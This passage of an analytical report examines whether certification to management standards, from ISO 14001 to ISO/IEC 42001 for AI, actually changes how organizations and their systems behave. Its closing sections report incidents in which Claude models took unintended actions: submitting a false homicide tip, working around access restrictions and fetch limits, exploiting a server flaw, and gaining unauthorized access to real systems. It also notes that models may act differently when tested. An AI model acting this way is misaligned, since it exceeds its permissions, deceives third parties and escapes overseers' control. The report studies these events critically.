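The test was strict, because a firm that did three stages well and neglected the fourth still counted as symbolic. It also relied on documents, which may favor firms with more office staff. The owner of a small plating shop might watch the tanks closely every day but keep few records. Eleven of the 19 medium-sized firms passed (58%), compared with five of the 26 small ones (19%). Most of the medium-sized firms had a department of three people to run the system, while most small firms left it to one person.

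The classification also describes procedures rather than pollution, so it doesn't show whether the 16 firms polluted less than the rest. They might have, since plants that implemented the standard well performed better in Aravind and Christmann's American data.

Other organizations have behaved the same way, though Greek firms in a severe recession may be an extreme case. Olivier Boiral's *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), a study of nine certified organizations, describes largely ceremonial uses of the standard, such as staff preparing records shortly before audits.

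### Customers who check

*Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed 172 suppliers in China that were certified to ISO 9000. Suppliers complied more fully when their customers cared about the standard and monitored them closely, and when they expected customers to punish lapses. This would be expected if firms comply mainly because they are being watched.

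If suppliers comply because customers monitor them, a buyer who stops checking because a supplier is certified removes part of that supplier's reason to follow the standard. The survey alone can't establish that monitoring causes compliance, since demanding customers may choose better suppliers in the first place.

Rolls-Royce reportedly sent its own staff to accompany auditors after finding that the certification bodies it had hired differed greatly in their assessments. *Labeling Schemes or Labeling Scams?* (Mil-Homens, 2011), a dissertation on how auditors in the United States view ISO 14001, cites this case.

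### What American auditors saw

For a dissertation, Mil-Homens interviewed 40 accredited lead auditors between November 2006 and February 2007, mostly by telephone, and read discussions on an online forum for auditors and managers. While an environmental manager usually knows one company's system well, an auditor sees dozens, and one auditor in the dissertation did about 50 audits a year.

According to these auditors, only a small minority of companies wanted an environmental management system for its own sake. Most sought certification because a customer or parent company required it, or because they had agreed to it in a legal settlement over pollution violations. These companies tended to choose easy targets that paid for themselves quickly, often by reducing waste. In some cases, the environmental program's only objective was to keep the certificate.

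One auditor described a surveillance visit to a large international company that had held quality and environmental management certificates for seven years. Its manuals consisted of the text of the standards, with the company's name in place of the word "organization". Several earlier auditors had seen these manuals without objecting.

On the forum, a manager whose audit was a month away asked whether to list an environmental problem that the company did not control well. Listing it might lead the auditor to notice the missing control, but the auditor might also notice if it was left out. An auditor replied that setting up the system for the auditor's benefit was a waste of time. The exchange shows how an audit can discourage the learning that a management system is supposed to produce.

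Consultants can also hinder learning. When a consultant identifies a plant's main environmental effects and writes its objectives, the plant's staff miss the part of the process that would have taught them the most. Several auditors complained that consultants made systems needlessly complicated to earn higher fees.

Even so, most of the auditors thought the standard had helped many companies improve their environmental performance, manage risks better and save money. Every certified company had to list its legal obligations and its effects on the environment, which many had never done before. Mil-Homens argues that this exercise, followed by regular monitoring, makes a company much less likely to break the law unknowingly.

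Some companies began reluctantly, with minimal targets, but grew more committed after one or two rounds of audits as they saw savings. Others never moved beyond the minimum. Growing commitment may help explain why, in Boiral and colleagues' review, the standard tended to work better at firms that had been certified longer.

A plant's manager could matter as much as the company. One auditor visited two plants of a company under a legal order from the Environmental Protection Agency. The first looked like a plant that had sought certification by choice. At the second, the manager resisted the changes the audit called for, and was gone when the auditor returned for a surveillance visit.

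Mil-Homens concludes that the standard's two uses undermine each other. Its flexibility helps a motivated company design a system that suits it, but also lets an unmotivated one get an empty certificate. When customers insist on a certificate, more unmotivated companies apply and look for the cheapest way to pass.

### Pressure on the auditors

The American interviews suggest how a milder version of the pressure on Gujarat's auditors can affect ISO auditors.

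Most of the auditors said their certification bodies fully supported thorough audits, but a few felt pressure to keep clients happy. One had been told to interpret the standard less strictly after clients complained. Another, after being dismissed twice, decided to be friendlier and write up only the nonconformities that seemed most important. A third recalled asking people at a certification body meeting whether they had recorded a nonconformity in the previous six months. Nobody raised a hand, and only two people did when asked about the previous year.

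Auditors call this "soft grading", and it can have causes other than fear of losing a client. At least one certification body expected its auditors to review the client's corrections later, so each nonconformity they reported gave them more work, usually without extra pay. An auditor who trusted a client might also mention a problem in conversation and leave it out of the report. A report without nonconformities can therefore mean either that the management system is sound or that the auditor was lenient.

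Certification bodies also competed on price. One auditor said some competitors would do a three-day audit in two and a half days, or charge $1,000 a day when the auditor's firm charged $1,800. A shorter audit leaves less time to follow up on anything odd.

Even auditors with no reason to be lenient disagreed about what they were supposed to examine. Those trained in environmental work thought an auditor should know the local rules before arriving and be able to recognize hazardous waste. Those from quality management thought the job was to compare the company's procedures with the standard, and the company's conduct with its procedures. One of them refused to audit for legal compliance at all and, on noticing a violation, would look only for the flaw in the procedure that had let it happen. At the plating shop, the first kind of auditor might compare the nickel readings with the discharge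 permit, while the second might check only that the shop had a working procedure for making that comparison.

Accreditation is supposed to even out such differences. The American accreditation body, ANAB, sent assessors to watch auditors at work. One interviewee said it watched about one audit a year for each standard at a large certification body, which might have a thousand auditors. Auditors knew when they were being watched, whereas the repeat measurements in Gujarat came without warning. Some interviewees said that colleagues who normally cut corners became strict for the day. Some auditors also suspected that ANAB was slow to expel bad certification bodies because it depended on their fees.

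### How far to trust these accounts

People have little reason to invent unflattering facts about themselves. A manager who admits to updating the records just before the audit is more credible than one who praises the system, particularly if the manager helped introduce it. Interviews are therefore good evidence that a practice exists and of how it works, but much weaker evidence of how common it is.

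Even 40 consistent accounts can't establish what percentage of certified companies had an empty system, partly because of how researchers found their interviewees. In Greece, researchers chose firms using information from certification bodies, and senior auditors encouraged the firms to take part. This may have left out the firms that the auditors would least want a researcher to see. In the United States, Mil-Homens started with an auditor from the online forum and found others through word of mouth. Aware of the problem, he also sought out recently accredited auditors and some on the West Coast, and heard much the same from them.

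Auditors may also be harsher on their rivals than the facts justify. Mil-Homens noticed that each auditor seemed to believe their own approach was right and others misunderstood the standard. Many of the worst stories came from auditors who had taken over a client from another certification body. Some of the faults they found may have arisen after the other body's last audit.

Interviewees may have withheld information. One auditor refused to be recorded and shared some of the most sensitive information only after the interview. Interviewees could edit their transcripts, and one deleted substantial parts to protect his identity. The interviews also took place soon after the first edition of ISO/IEC 17021, the common rules for certification bodies, was published, so later editions may have corrected some of the faults the interviewees described.

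### PIP and TÜV Rheinland

Litigation can reveal details that a company would not volunteer in an interview. Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018) reports that the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants around the world for almost two decades before investigators discovered that it was passing off cheap industrial silicone as medical silicone. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received the implants by the time they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

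European law allowed PIP to sell implants only after an assessment involving a "notified body", a private organization that a government has authorized to assess products or their makers. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. A case summary by Brick Court Chambers, a group of London barristers, describes TÜV Rheinland's role as auditing PIP's quality system. *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (Medical Xpress, 2015) reports that TÜV Rheinland maintained its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants.

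Courts took years to settle what the auditor, TÜV Rheinland, should have done. In 2013 a French court held it liable and ordered it to pay millions of euros to victims and distributors, but an appeals court reversed the decision in July 2015.

Meanwhile a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, had sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the company was not using an approved silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required of a notified body. In February 2017 the EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or look through a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill their obligations.

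This left open how an auditor would come across such evidence without looking for it. France's Court of Cassation answered this for PIP in October 2018, when it overturned the 2015 decision. TÜV Rheinland had stated that it checked PIP's records of raw materials, according to Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019). The court held that TÜV Rheinland should therefore have investigated further, and might then have found that PIP had bought far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

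Comparing purchases with sales takes only simple arithmetic. Suppose, using invented figures, that an implant contains 300 grams of gel and a company sells 100,000 implants a year. It needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show purchases of 10 tonnes, two thirds of the gel must have come from somewhere else. An auditor could discover this without opening an implant, but one who checks each set of records only against its own procedure might find both in order.

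The ruling could also discourage cautious certification bodies from looking at more than the rules require, because TÜV Rheinland's duty to investigate arose partly from its statement that it looked at the raw-material records.

In February 2021 an appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay €3,000 to each plaintiff in a case involving more than 13,000 women. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the judges considered the discrepancy between gel and implants obvious. Three months later, an appeals court in Paris dismissed the claims of many other plaintiffs, according to TÜV Rheinland's own statement, *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021). The Court of Cassation then reviewed four appeal rulings from across the litigation and definitively confirmed the company's liability. The French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the judges wrote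 that the company had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in April 2017, also changed what auditors must do. It required notified bodies to make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and to test samples of most types of device during those visits. This is close to the combination of measurement and surprise checks that worked in Gujarat.

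### The fire at Ali Enterprises

In September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Weeks earlier, the factory had obtained a certificate for SA8000, a standard for working conditions. Many workers could not get out because exits were locked and windows barred. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, which an audit of working conditions could not be expected to prevent. But SA8000 covers health and safety, so checking the emergency exits was part of the auditors' job.

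The two cases show different weaknesses. PIP's fraud involved a product that the auditor had no general duty to test, so a stricter audit of the same procedures might still have missed it. At Ali Enterprises, the standard covered the danger, and anyone who tried the doors could have found it. Adding requirements would help with the first problem but not the second, which calls for auditors who visit unannounced and report what they find.

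Neither case shows how often certification fails. With about 740,000 ISO 14001 certificates in force, even one serious failure a year for every 10,000 certificates would produce about 74 cases a year for journalists and courts to examine, while audits that prevented a failure would attract no attention. PIP is an especially poor guide to frequency because the law required an outside assessment of every company that sold breast implants in Europe. Any fraud by a legal seller would therefore have happened under a certificate, no matter how many other frauds the audits had prevented.

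## How a requirement in ISO/IEC 42001 could reach a deployed model

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can affect deployed behavior only if someone changes an AI system because of something the standard requires. Readers can use the standard's text to trace how that could happen and what could prevent it. ISO wrote the standard with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The first edition is ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), and European standards bodies adopted the text unchanged in March 2026.

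### The requirements in clauses 4 to 10

Every certified organization must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10, which *CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) breaks down into 159 audit questions. Under clause 4, the organization decides what the management system will cover and determines its role for each AI system, such as developer, provider or user. It also lists who has a stake in its AI, such as customers and regulators, and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Under clause 5, top management assigns responsibilities and adopts an AI policy that includes a commitment to meet applicable requirements. An auditor would read these documents and ask managers whether the organization works the way the documents describe.

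The planning requirements in clause 6 relate more directly to model behavior. The organization must set criteria for which risks are acceptable, then estimate each risk's likelihood and its consequences for the organization, individuals and society. It chooses controls for the risks it considers too high, and a designated manager approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. A separate impact assessment examines how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people. The organization must also set objectives for its AI work, which must be "measurable (if practicable)".

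Clause 7 covers resources, staff competence and records. Clause 8 requires the organization to carry out its plans, control changes and monitor whether its controls work. Clause 9 requires measurement, internal audits and regular reviews by top management, and clause 10 requires the organization to correct nonconformities.

The definition of performance in ISO/IEC 42001 includes the results an organization achieves by using AI systems, and ISO/IEC warn in a note that a control may not have the intended effect. But effectiveness, as in ISO 9001, means achieving what the organization itself planned.

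### Controls that bear on behavior

Annex A lists 38 controls, and the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it word for word. *ISO 42001* (Sigman, 2025), an article by a manager at the certification body Schellman, describes compliance with these 38 controls as part of the certification requirements. The annex itself is less strict and states that organizations need not use them all. An organization can justify leaving one out if, for example, its risk assessment found it unnecessary. Annex B gives advice on each control, and organizations may modify or ignore this advice without explaining why in their statement of applicability.

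The table lists the requirements most likely to affect an AI system's behavior, with their numbers in the standard. The third column gives only examples of evidence, because auditors choose what to sample.

| Requirement | What the organization must do | What an auditor could examine | What the organization decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6.1.2, 8.2) | Estimate the consequences and likelihood of AI risks and compare them with its criteria | The method, and whether repeated assessments give consistent results | Which risks are acceptable |
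| Impact assessment (6.1.4, 8.4, A.5) | Assess possible effects on individuals, groups and society | The written assessment, and whether the risk assessment took it into account | How much harm to tolerate |
| Data (A.7) | Record where data came from, set quality requirements and ensure the data meet them | Records of sources and quality checks for a few data sets | The quality requirements |
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | Define tests and criteria for using them | Test plans and results | What to test and what counts as a pass |
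| Deployment (A.6.2.5) | Write a deployment plan and meet "appropriate requirements" first | The approval to deploy, compared with the test results | Which requirements are appropriate |
| Monitoring (9.1, A.6.2.6) | Decide what to measure, how and when, and analyze the results | Monitoring reports, and what staff did about bad results | The measures and warning levels |
| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Keep logs at least while the system is in use | A sample of logs | Which events to log |
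| Suppliers (8.1, A.10) | Divide responsibilities and check that what it buys fits its own approach to AI | Contracts and supplier reviews | What to demand of suppliers |
| Corrective action (10.2) | Correct nonconformities, consider removing their causes and check the result | A few cases, from discovery to correction | Which missed targets its procedures treat as nonconformities |

None of these requirements sets a level of performance. The firmest minimum requirements are for activities, such as keeping logs while the system is in use. ISO/IEC define even data quality by whether the data meet the organization's own requirements.

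A control's effect also depends on its wording. The control on verification and validation requires an organization to define its tests, but not to withhold a system that fails them. The deployment control adds that obligation, but the organization decides which requirements are appropriate.

ISO/IEC have drafted more technical guidance in separate documents, one on how to verify and validate AI systems and another on event logs. According to a University of Edinburgh lecture, *Implementation of 42001*, the controls for an AI system's life cycle set requirements for the process but leave many details undefined.

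Validaitor's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Controls*, a manual for compliance software, gives an idea of the records an auditor might see. Users score the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, choose whether to avoid, transfer, mitigate or accept it, and briefly explain their choice. One button adds a default list of interested parties, which users should adapt. The software treats the requirement to make AI management part of core business processes as "automatically fulfilled" once users complete certain other items.

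A careful company could use such software well, but a company that maintains its management system only for the auditor, as many of the certified Greek manufacturers did, could produce much the same entries. To tell the two apart, an auditor would have to check whether the AI systems changed as a result.

### What auditors must know and what the certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42006, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), sets the rules for those who audit AI management systems. Each auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, and at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection. Auditors also need at least one year of experience related to AI systems, 24 hours of audit training and previous experience auditing management systems. Through 2027, a lead auditor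 can substitute three information-security audits for the three ISO/IEC 42001 audits otherwise required.

One year of AI experience is little preparation for judging whether a company has tested a complex model properly. But the audit team as a whole must understand the client's products, the relevant AI technologies and all the controls in Annex A. It must also be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people to the relevant parts of the client's management system. For example, an auditor who learns that a chatbot has misled customers should be able to work out which procedure should have caught the problem.

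Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client intends to withhold any confidential information, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the auditors need that information to do an adequate audit, they cannot go ahead until the client grants access. These rules can give auditors detailed information about an AI system, but they don't require auditors to run the system and measure its errors.

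ISO/IEC 42006 also addresses some of the conflicts of interest that Mil-Homens's auditors described. A certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also may not perform their internal audits or outsource the certification work. But the client still chooses and pays the certification body.

Every certificate must state that it does not authorize the labeling of products, processes or services, so a certified bank can't use its certificate to put a mark of approval on its chatbot. To do that, the bank would need separate product certification, which ISO notes can include an audit of the management system.

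The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so buyers can ask for that exact document, though the supplier may refuse to share it.

### Ways to change what an AI system does

A company can change a deployed system's behavior in only a few ways. The table matches each one with a requirement that could lead the company to use it, using a bank's chatbot as an example.

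| What the company changes | Example | Requirement that could prompt it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data or training | Retrain the model on correct answers to fee questions | Data quality (A.7.4), corrective action (10.2) |
| System instructions, the standing text a model receives before each conversation | Tell the chatbot to ask which account the customer has | System requirements (A.6.2.2), corrective action (10.2) |
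| Filters that check inputs or outputs | Block answers that quote a fee missing from the price list | Risk treatment (6.1.3) |
| Tool permissions, which determine what the model can do in other software | Let the chatbot look up a fee but not waive it | Impact assessment (6.1.4), intended use (A.9.4) |
| The decision to release or withdraw | Delay the launch until the chatbot passes its tests | Risk criteria (6.1.1), deployment (A.6.2.5) |

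Annex A has separate controls for data and deployment. Neither the clauses nor the annex mentions system instructions, filters or tool permissions, so a company will change these only if its staff find a problem and decide to address it this way.

If the bank's risk assessment finds that the chatbot sometimes misquotes fees, the bank could instead add a disclaimer, buy insurance against claims or accept the risk. It could record any of these as a properly approved response, and the chatbot would still give the same answers.

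### An invented example of a bank's chatbot

In this invented example, a bank's chatbot answers 50,000 questions about fees each month and gets 4% of them wrong, or about 2,000. In its impact assessment, the bank identified wrong fee information as a financial harm to customers. It set an objective of no more than 2% wrong answers.

Each month, staff draw 1,000 fee answers at random from the event logs and compare them with the price list. This month they find 40 wrong answers, an error rate of 4%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.8% to 5.2%, so the excess over the 2% objective is unlikely to be due to chance.

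The bank's own procedure treats a missed objective as a nonconformity, so clause 10.2 applies. The bank first limits the damage by making the chatbot answer fee questions with a link to the price list and by refunding customers who lost money because of a wrong answer.

Staff then look for the cause. In 30 of the 40 cases, the chatbot had used last year's price list, which was still in its library of reference documents. In the other ten, it had confused two types of account. Staff also search the library for other outdated documents, because the standard requires the organization to determine whether similar faults exist elsewhere.

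The bank corrects the fault by deleting the old price list. It also instructs the chatbot to ask which account the customer has, and adds a filter that blocks any amount missing from the current list. Finally, it changes its procedure so that staff can't complete a price change until they have updated the library, which should prevent the same fault next year.

Staff retest the chatbot on 1,000 new questions and find ten wrong answers, or 1%, with a confidence interval of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The bank lets the chatbot answer fee questions again and checks the next month's logs to see whether the improvement holds in real use. If it does, wrong answers fall from about 2,000 to about 500 a month.

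In this case the management system changed the chatbot's behavior. The certificate may have contributed nothing, since an uncertified bank following the same procedures would have found and corrected the same fault. If the bank had stopped taking its monthly samples when staff were busy, and resumed because an audit was coming, the certificate would have contributed to the change.

Now suppose the bank had set its tolerance at 5% instead of 2%. Staff draw the same sample, find the same 40 wrong answers and record that the chatbot has met its objective. Nobody opens a nonconformity or looks for the old price list. The bank can show the auditor a documented objective, monthly measurements, results within the target and a manager's signature accepting the remaining risk. It receives its certificate, and the chatbot continues to give about 2,000 wrong answers a month.

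The records may even look better than in the first version, because they contain no nonconformity. The certificate would look the same, so customers could not tell the two chatbots apart from it alone.

An auditor could ask the bank to justify the 5%. The standard requires objectives to take account of applicable requirements, so a bank that ignored a law or contract demanding accurate fee information would not conform. The auditor could also ask for evidence of continual improvement, but the standard requires improvement of the management system, so the bank might point to better staff training or more complete records. Without an outside limit, the auditor has no figure to show that 5% is too high.

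### Where the path breaks

A bank could avoid the question by leaving the chatbot out of the certificate's scope. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* by the AIQI Consortium, an industry group, the organization seeking certification can be a single department of a larger one. The bank could therefore certify only the department that uses AI to detect fraud. "Top management" would then mean the people who run that department, so the bank's board would not have to review anything.

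The AIQI Consortium says that even a new company that is not yet fully operational may be able to get certified if its policies and procedures are in place. Such a company might be certified before it has deployed any AI system.

Even when the system is within the scope, the company's choice of threshold can still keep the requirement from affecting the model, as it did in the example. Staff can at least compare a 5% tolerance with a measurement. If a company instead describes a risk as "medium" and accepts it, it is hard to establish later that the system performed worse than planned.

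Work that conforms to the standard can also vary widely in quality. Surve and colleagues created a synthetic audit of a company running autonomous vehicles and rated the practices behind each audit entry, for example on how consistently staff applied and monitored them. Of the entries, 89.9% conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of those reached the category they called high assurance. Other scoring methods gave shares from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because the data were synthetic, these figures illustrate how practices can conform without being strong, but they do not measure how often this happens at real companies.

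Tests can miss the fault if they don't resemble real use. Suppose bank staff test the chatbot only on short, clear questions and find that it gets 1% wrong. In real use, 30% of the questions are more complicated, perhaps because a customer has several accounts, and the chatbot gets 11% of those wrong. Its overall error rate is then 4% (0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 11%). Some models may also behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. A bank that samples real conversations can detect such differences, so it is better protected than one that tests only before launch.

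Monitoring may come too late for rare and dangerous situations. Surve and colleagues discuss a Cruise robotaxi accident in October 2023, two months before ISO/IEC 42001 was published. Another vehicle propelled a pedestrian into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi stopped, then began a programmed maneuver to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath. Remote staff could not intervene in time. A management system could have prevented this only if someone had anticipated the situation and tested for it, or had restricted the maneuver for another reason.

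Updates to a model can make earlier tests and audits obsolete. If a supplier updates the chatbot's model every month, the auditors visit only once for every 12 versions. Between visits, the bank must reassess its risks when a significant change occurs, but it decides which changes are significant and may not know about some of them. The rule on impact assessments is even weaker, because it requires a new assessment at planned intervals or when someone proposes a significant change. An unannounced update by a supplier might not trigger one.

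According to Sigman, a yearly surveillance audit focuses on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the Annex A controls. Auditors could use it to check whether the bank retested the chatbot after each update. However, the AIQI Consortium reports that no widely adopted standard fully covers how to keep a model's performance consistent when a company retrains it. Auditors therefore have little outside guidance for judging whether the retests were adequate. The bank's monthly samples would be a better safeguard than the audit because they could reveal a harmful update within weeks.

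A bank that finds the fault may still be unable to correct its cause, because a bank that rents access to another company's model usually can't retrain it. If an update makes the model worse at distinguishing between accounts, the bank can revise the instructions or add filters, but these may not be enough. It can also switch to another supplier or withdraw the chatbot, though either may be expensive.

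The supplier might have its own ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but that certificate covers the supplier's procedures and thresholds. The supplier may measure average accuracy across many customers and never notice errors about one bank's fees. Annex A includes a control that requires an organization to allocate responsibilities among itself, its suppliers and its customers. This control could help if the contract limits the error rate, requires notice of updates and commits the supplier to correcting faults. If the contract only makes the bank responsible for checking the answers, both companies can conform to the standard while the fault remains.

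### The case for leaving thresholds open

Defenders of the standard can reply that it could not sensibly set thresholds, because it applies to organizations of every size and type that provide or use AI. An error rate of 4% may be harmless when a system recommends films and intolerable when it calculates drug doses, so any single limit would be too strict for some uses or too lax for others. According to the University of Edinburgh lecture, standards become more prescriptive as their field becomes more specialized. On this view, numerical limits belong in rules for banking, medicine or road vehicles, and a general standard should require companies to have procedures for meeting them.

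Such procedures could also make later rules about results easier to enforce. Suppose a regulator decides that banks' chatbots may give wrong fee information in no more than 1% of answers. A bank that already keeps logs, draws monthly samples and records which model version was in use can quickly check whether it complies, and the regulator can draw its own sample from the same logs. Without logs, neither the bank nor the regulator could reconstruct what the chatbot told customers in earlier months.

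The new limit would also give certification auditors a figure to check the bank's tolerance against. A certified bank must commit to meeting applicable requirements and take them into account in its objectives, so it could no longer justify a tolerance of 5%. Auditors could object to that tolerance under the existing edition of ISO/IEC 42001.

This is a good argument for combining the standard with rules about results, but it does little for customers while no such rules exist. Limits also need honest measurement. Gujarat's plants had legal pollution limits, but their auditors still reported many readings above those limits as compliant.

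The standard lets companies keep their thresholds and results private. The variety of AI systems does not explain this, because each certified company could publish the error rate it tolerates and the latest rate it has measured, whether its system recommends films or answers questions about bank fees. Customers could then see, for example, that one certified bank tolerates 2% wrong answers and another 5%.

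## What has been observed at certified AI companies

AWS announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024, the first at a major cloud provider. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, followed on January 13, 2025, with a certificate from Schellman. By late March, Microsoft (2025) had one for two of its Copilot assistants. Salesforce, which sells business software, has announced a certificate for its AI agents and related products. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page shows an "ISO 42001 Certified" badge without a starting date.

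### What the certificates cover

The companies differ in how precisely they describe the coverage.

| Company | Coverage, as the company describes it |
|---|---|
| AWS | In November 2024: Amazon Bedrock (access to AI models from several developers), Q Business (an office assistant), Textract (reading scanned documents) and Transcribe (turning speech into text) |
| Anthropic | Its AI management system; a help article lists the standard among the credentials for commercial products such as Claude for Work |
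| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat; also Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot |
| OpenAI | Its consumer and business AI products and models, as both producer and provider |
| Salesforce | Agentforce, Einstein and Slack AI |

OpenAI's description is the broadest, since it includes the models themselves. But customers can't easily check which products it covers. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table updated on July 28, 2026, lists the products covered by each of several security and privacy audits but has no column for ISO/IEC 42001.

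One certificate covers the management of all four AWS services, though they can fail in very different ways. Transcribe's mistakes are usually wrong words, whereas the models available through Bedrock can produce almost any text. A bank that runs its chatbot on Claude through Bedrock buys from two certified companies, but it can't learn from their certificates how often the chatbot will be wrong.

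Anthropic described its certification as validating a framework that includes "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended". The standard lets the company define the tests and the intended behavior, so a certificate can confirm that Anthropic has a process for such testing, but not that Claude achieved any particular score. Readers could still take the description as assurance about Claude's behavior.

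Microsoft makes both the certificate and the audit report for Microsoft 365 available through an online portal. This is unusual, and the report could let researchers compare what the auditors examined with how the products behave.

### An audit with no findings

AWS reported "no findings" after its November 2025 surveillance audit, which most likely means that the auditors recorded no nonconformities in what they sampled. Auditors can also note milder concerns, often called opportunities for improvement, which don't count as nonconformities. The phrase does not mean that the auditors tested the four services and found no errors.

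At the plating shop, a nickel reading above the target was a nonconformity only if staff failed to act on it. Likewise, AWS could pass without a finding even if Transcribe got more words wrong than planned, as long as staff had noticed and started a correction. Customers can therefore learn more from the audit result about how AWS responds to errors than about how many there are.

Lenient auditing weakens even that evidence, as the American auditors' accounts of "soft grading" suggest. Suppose 80% of well-run management systems and 60% of poorly run ones pass a surveillance audit without a finding. If a customer initially thinks a company's system is equally likely to be well run or poorly run, a clean audit should raise the probability that it is well run from 50% to only 57%.

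### Early research on the standard

*CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) cites two empirical papers on organizations that adopted ISO/IEC 42001, one on logistics (Mazzinghy and others, 2025) and one on clinical settings (Ranjbar and others, 2024). According to *CORTEX*, the papers report gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust.

These results describe the organizations and what people think of them, not the behavior of their AI systems. A hospital could gain its patients' trust by announcing a certificate while its diagnostic software made as many mistakes as before. The 2024 paper also came out within about a year of the standard, which left little time to observe lasting effects.

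Counting cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, would not show whether certified or uncertified companies had safer AI systems. The database does not record how much people use each system, and well-known companies attract more reports. Muhammad and colleagues drew on more than 1,200 of its cases to develop a method for scoring risks. They point out that ISO/IEC 42001 does not define a common classification of AI failures, so companies' own incident logs would be difficult to compare too.

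### Claude's actions on real websites

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about unsolved killings. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 the model filled out the form for one of the cases. According to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the model wrote in the false tip, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank.

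The website's records marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it 81 days later, on October 7, when Anthropic notified them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of unintended action, some of them on websites run by American government agencies:

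- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in Claude's tool for fetching web pages

Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The police tip may have had a different cause, since the model had instructions to perform tasks on the page and filling in a tip form is an obvious one. If so, the exercise's designers should have excluded pages where a made-up entry could do harm, or used copies of the websites.

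Anthropic informed the White House and the agencies involved, and said it was modifying its training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

### Whether the certificate applied

Anthropic's certificate was probably in force in July 2026, since the usual three-year term would run until about the start of 2028.

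It is less clear whether the certificate covered the work that led to the false tip. The help article that lists the standard among Anthropic's credentials is about commercial products, and the company's announcement of the certificate does not mention internal evaluations. The certificate could cover a model as a product that Anthropic sells but not as the subject of an internal exercise. But a company can hardly manage a product without testing it, so a scope limited to products might still include some evaluations. Answering this would require the scope statement and the audit plan.

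If the exercise was outside the scope, the auditors had no reason to examine it, and the false tip is poor evidence about the processes they did examine. If it was within the scope, the standard required Anthropic to monitor its systems and correct nonconformities, but Anthropic would still have decided what to monitor and how often.

### Late detection and wide correction

Anthropic had kept good enough records to reconstruct what its models had done, but was slow to find the problems in them. A Ukrainian news story by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, reports that the website cases emerged in a review that began in July. Anthropic may therefore have found the false tip well before October and spent part of the 81 days investigating it and deciding whom to tell.

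A more serious group of incidents also took months to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases. In August it noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case from January.

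Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, mostly by looking for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity.

After a nonconformity, ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organization to determine whether similar faults exist elsewhere, and this wider search resembles that step. But Anthropic found the gap in its first search while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and does not credit an ISO audit with the discovery. If four of 481 million transcripts contain a serious incident, an auditor who reads 1,000 at random has about one chance in 120,000 of seeing any of them. An auditor could more usefully ask how the company decides which transcripts to search, and check whether it has left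 out any that it should include.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also describes a new classifier that flags, in real time, attempts to escape a testing environment and unexpected internet access. It then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier would probably not have stopped the police tip, because Haiku was using web pages as instructed. Cutting off live web access would have stopped it, though it also prevents Anthropic from testing how its models handle real websites.

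### Why the incidents can't measure the certificate's effect

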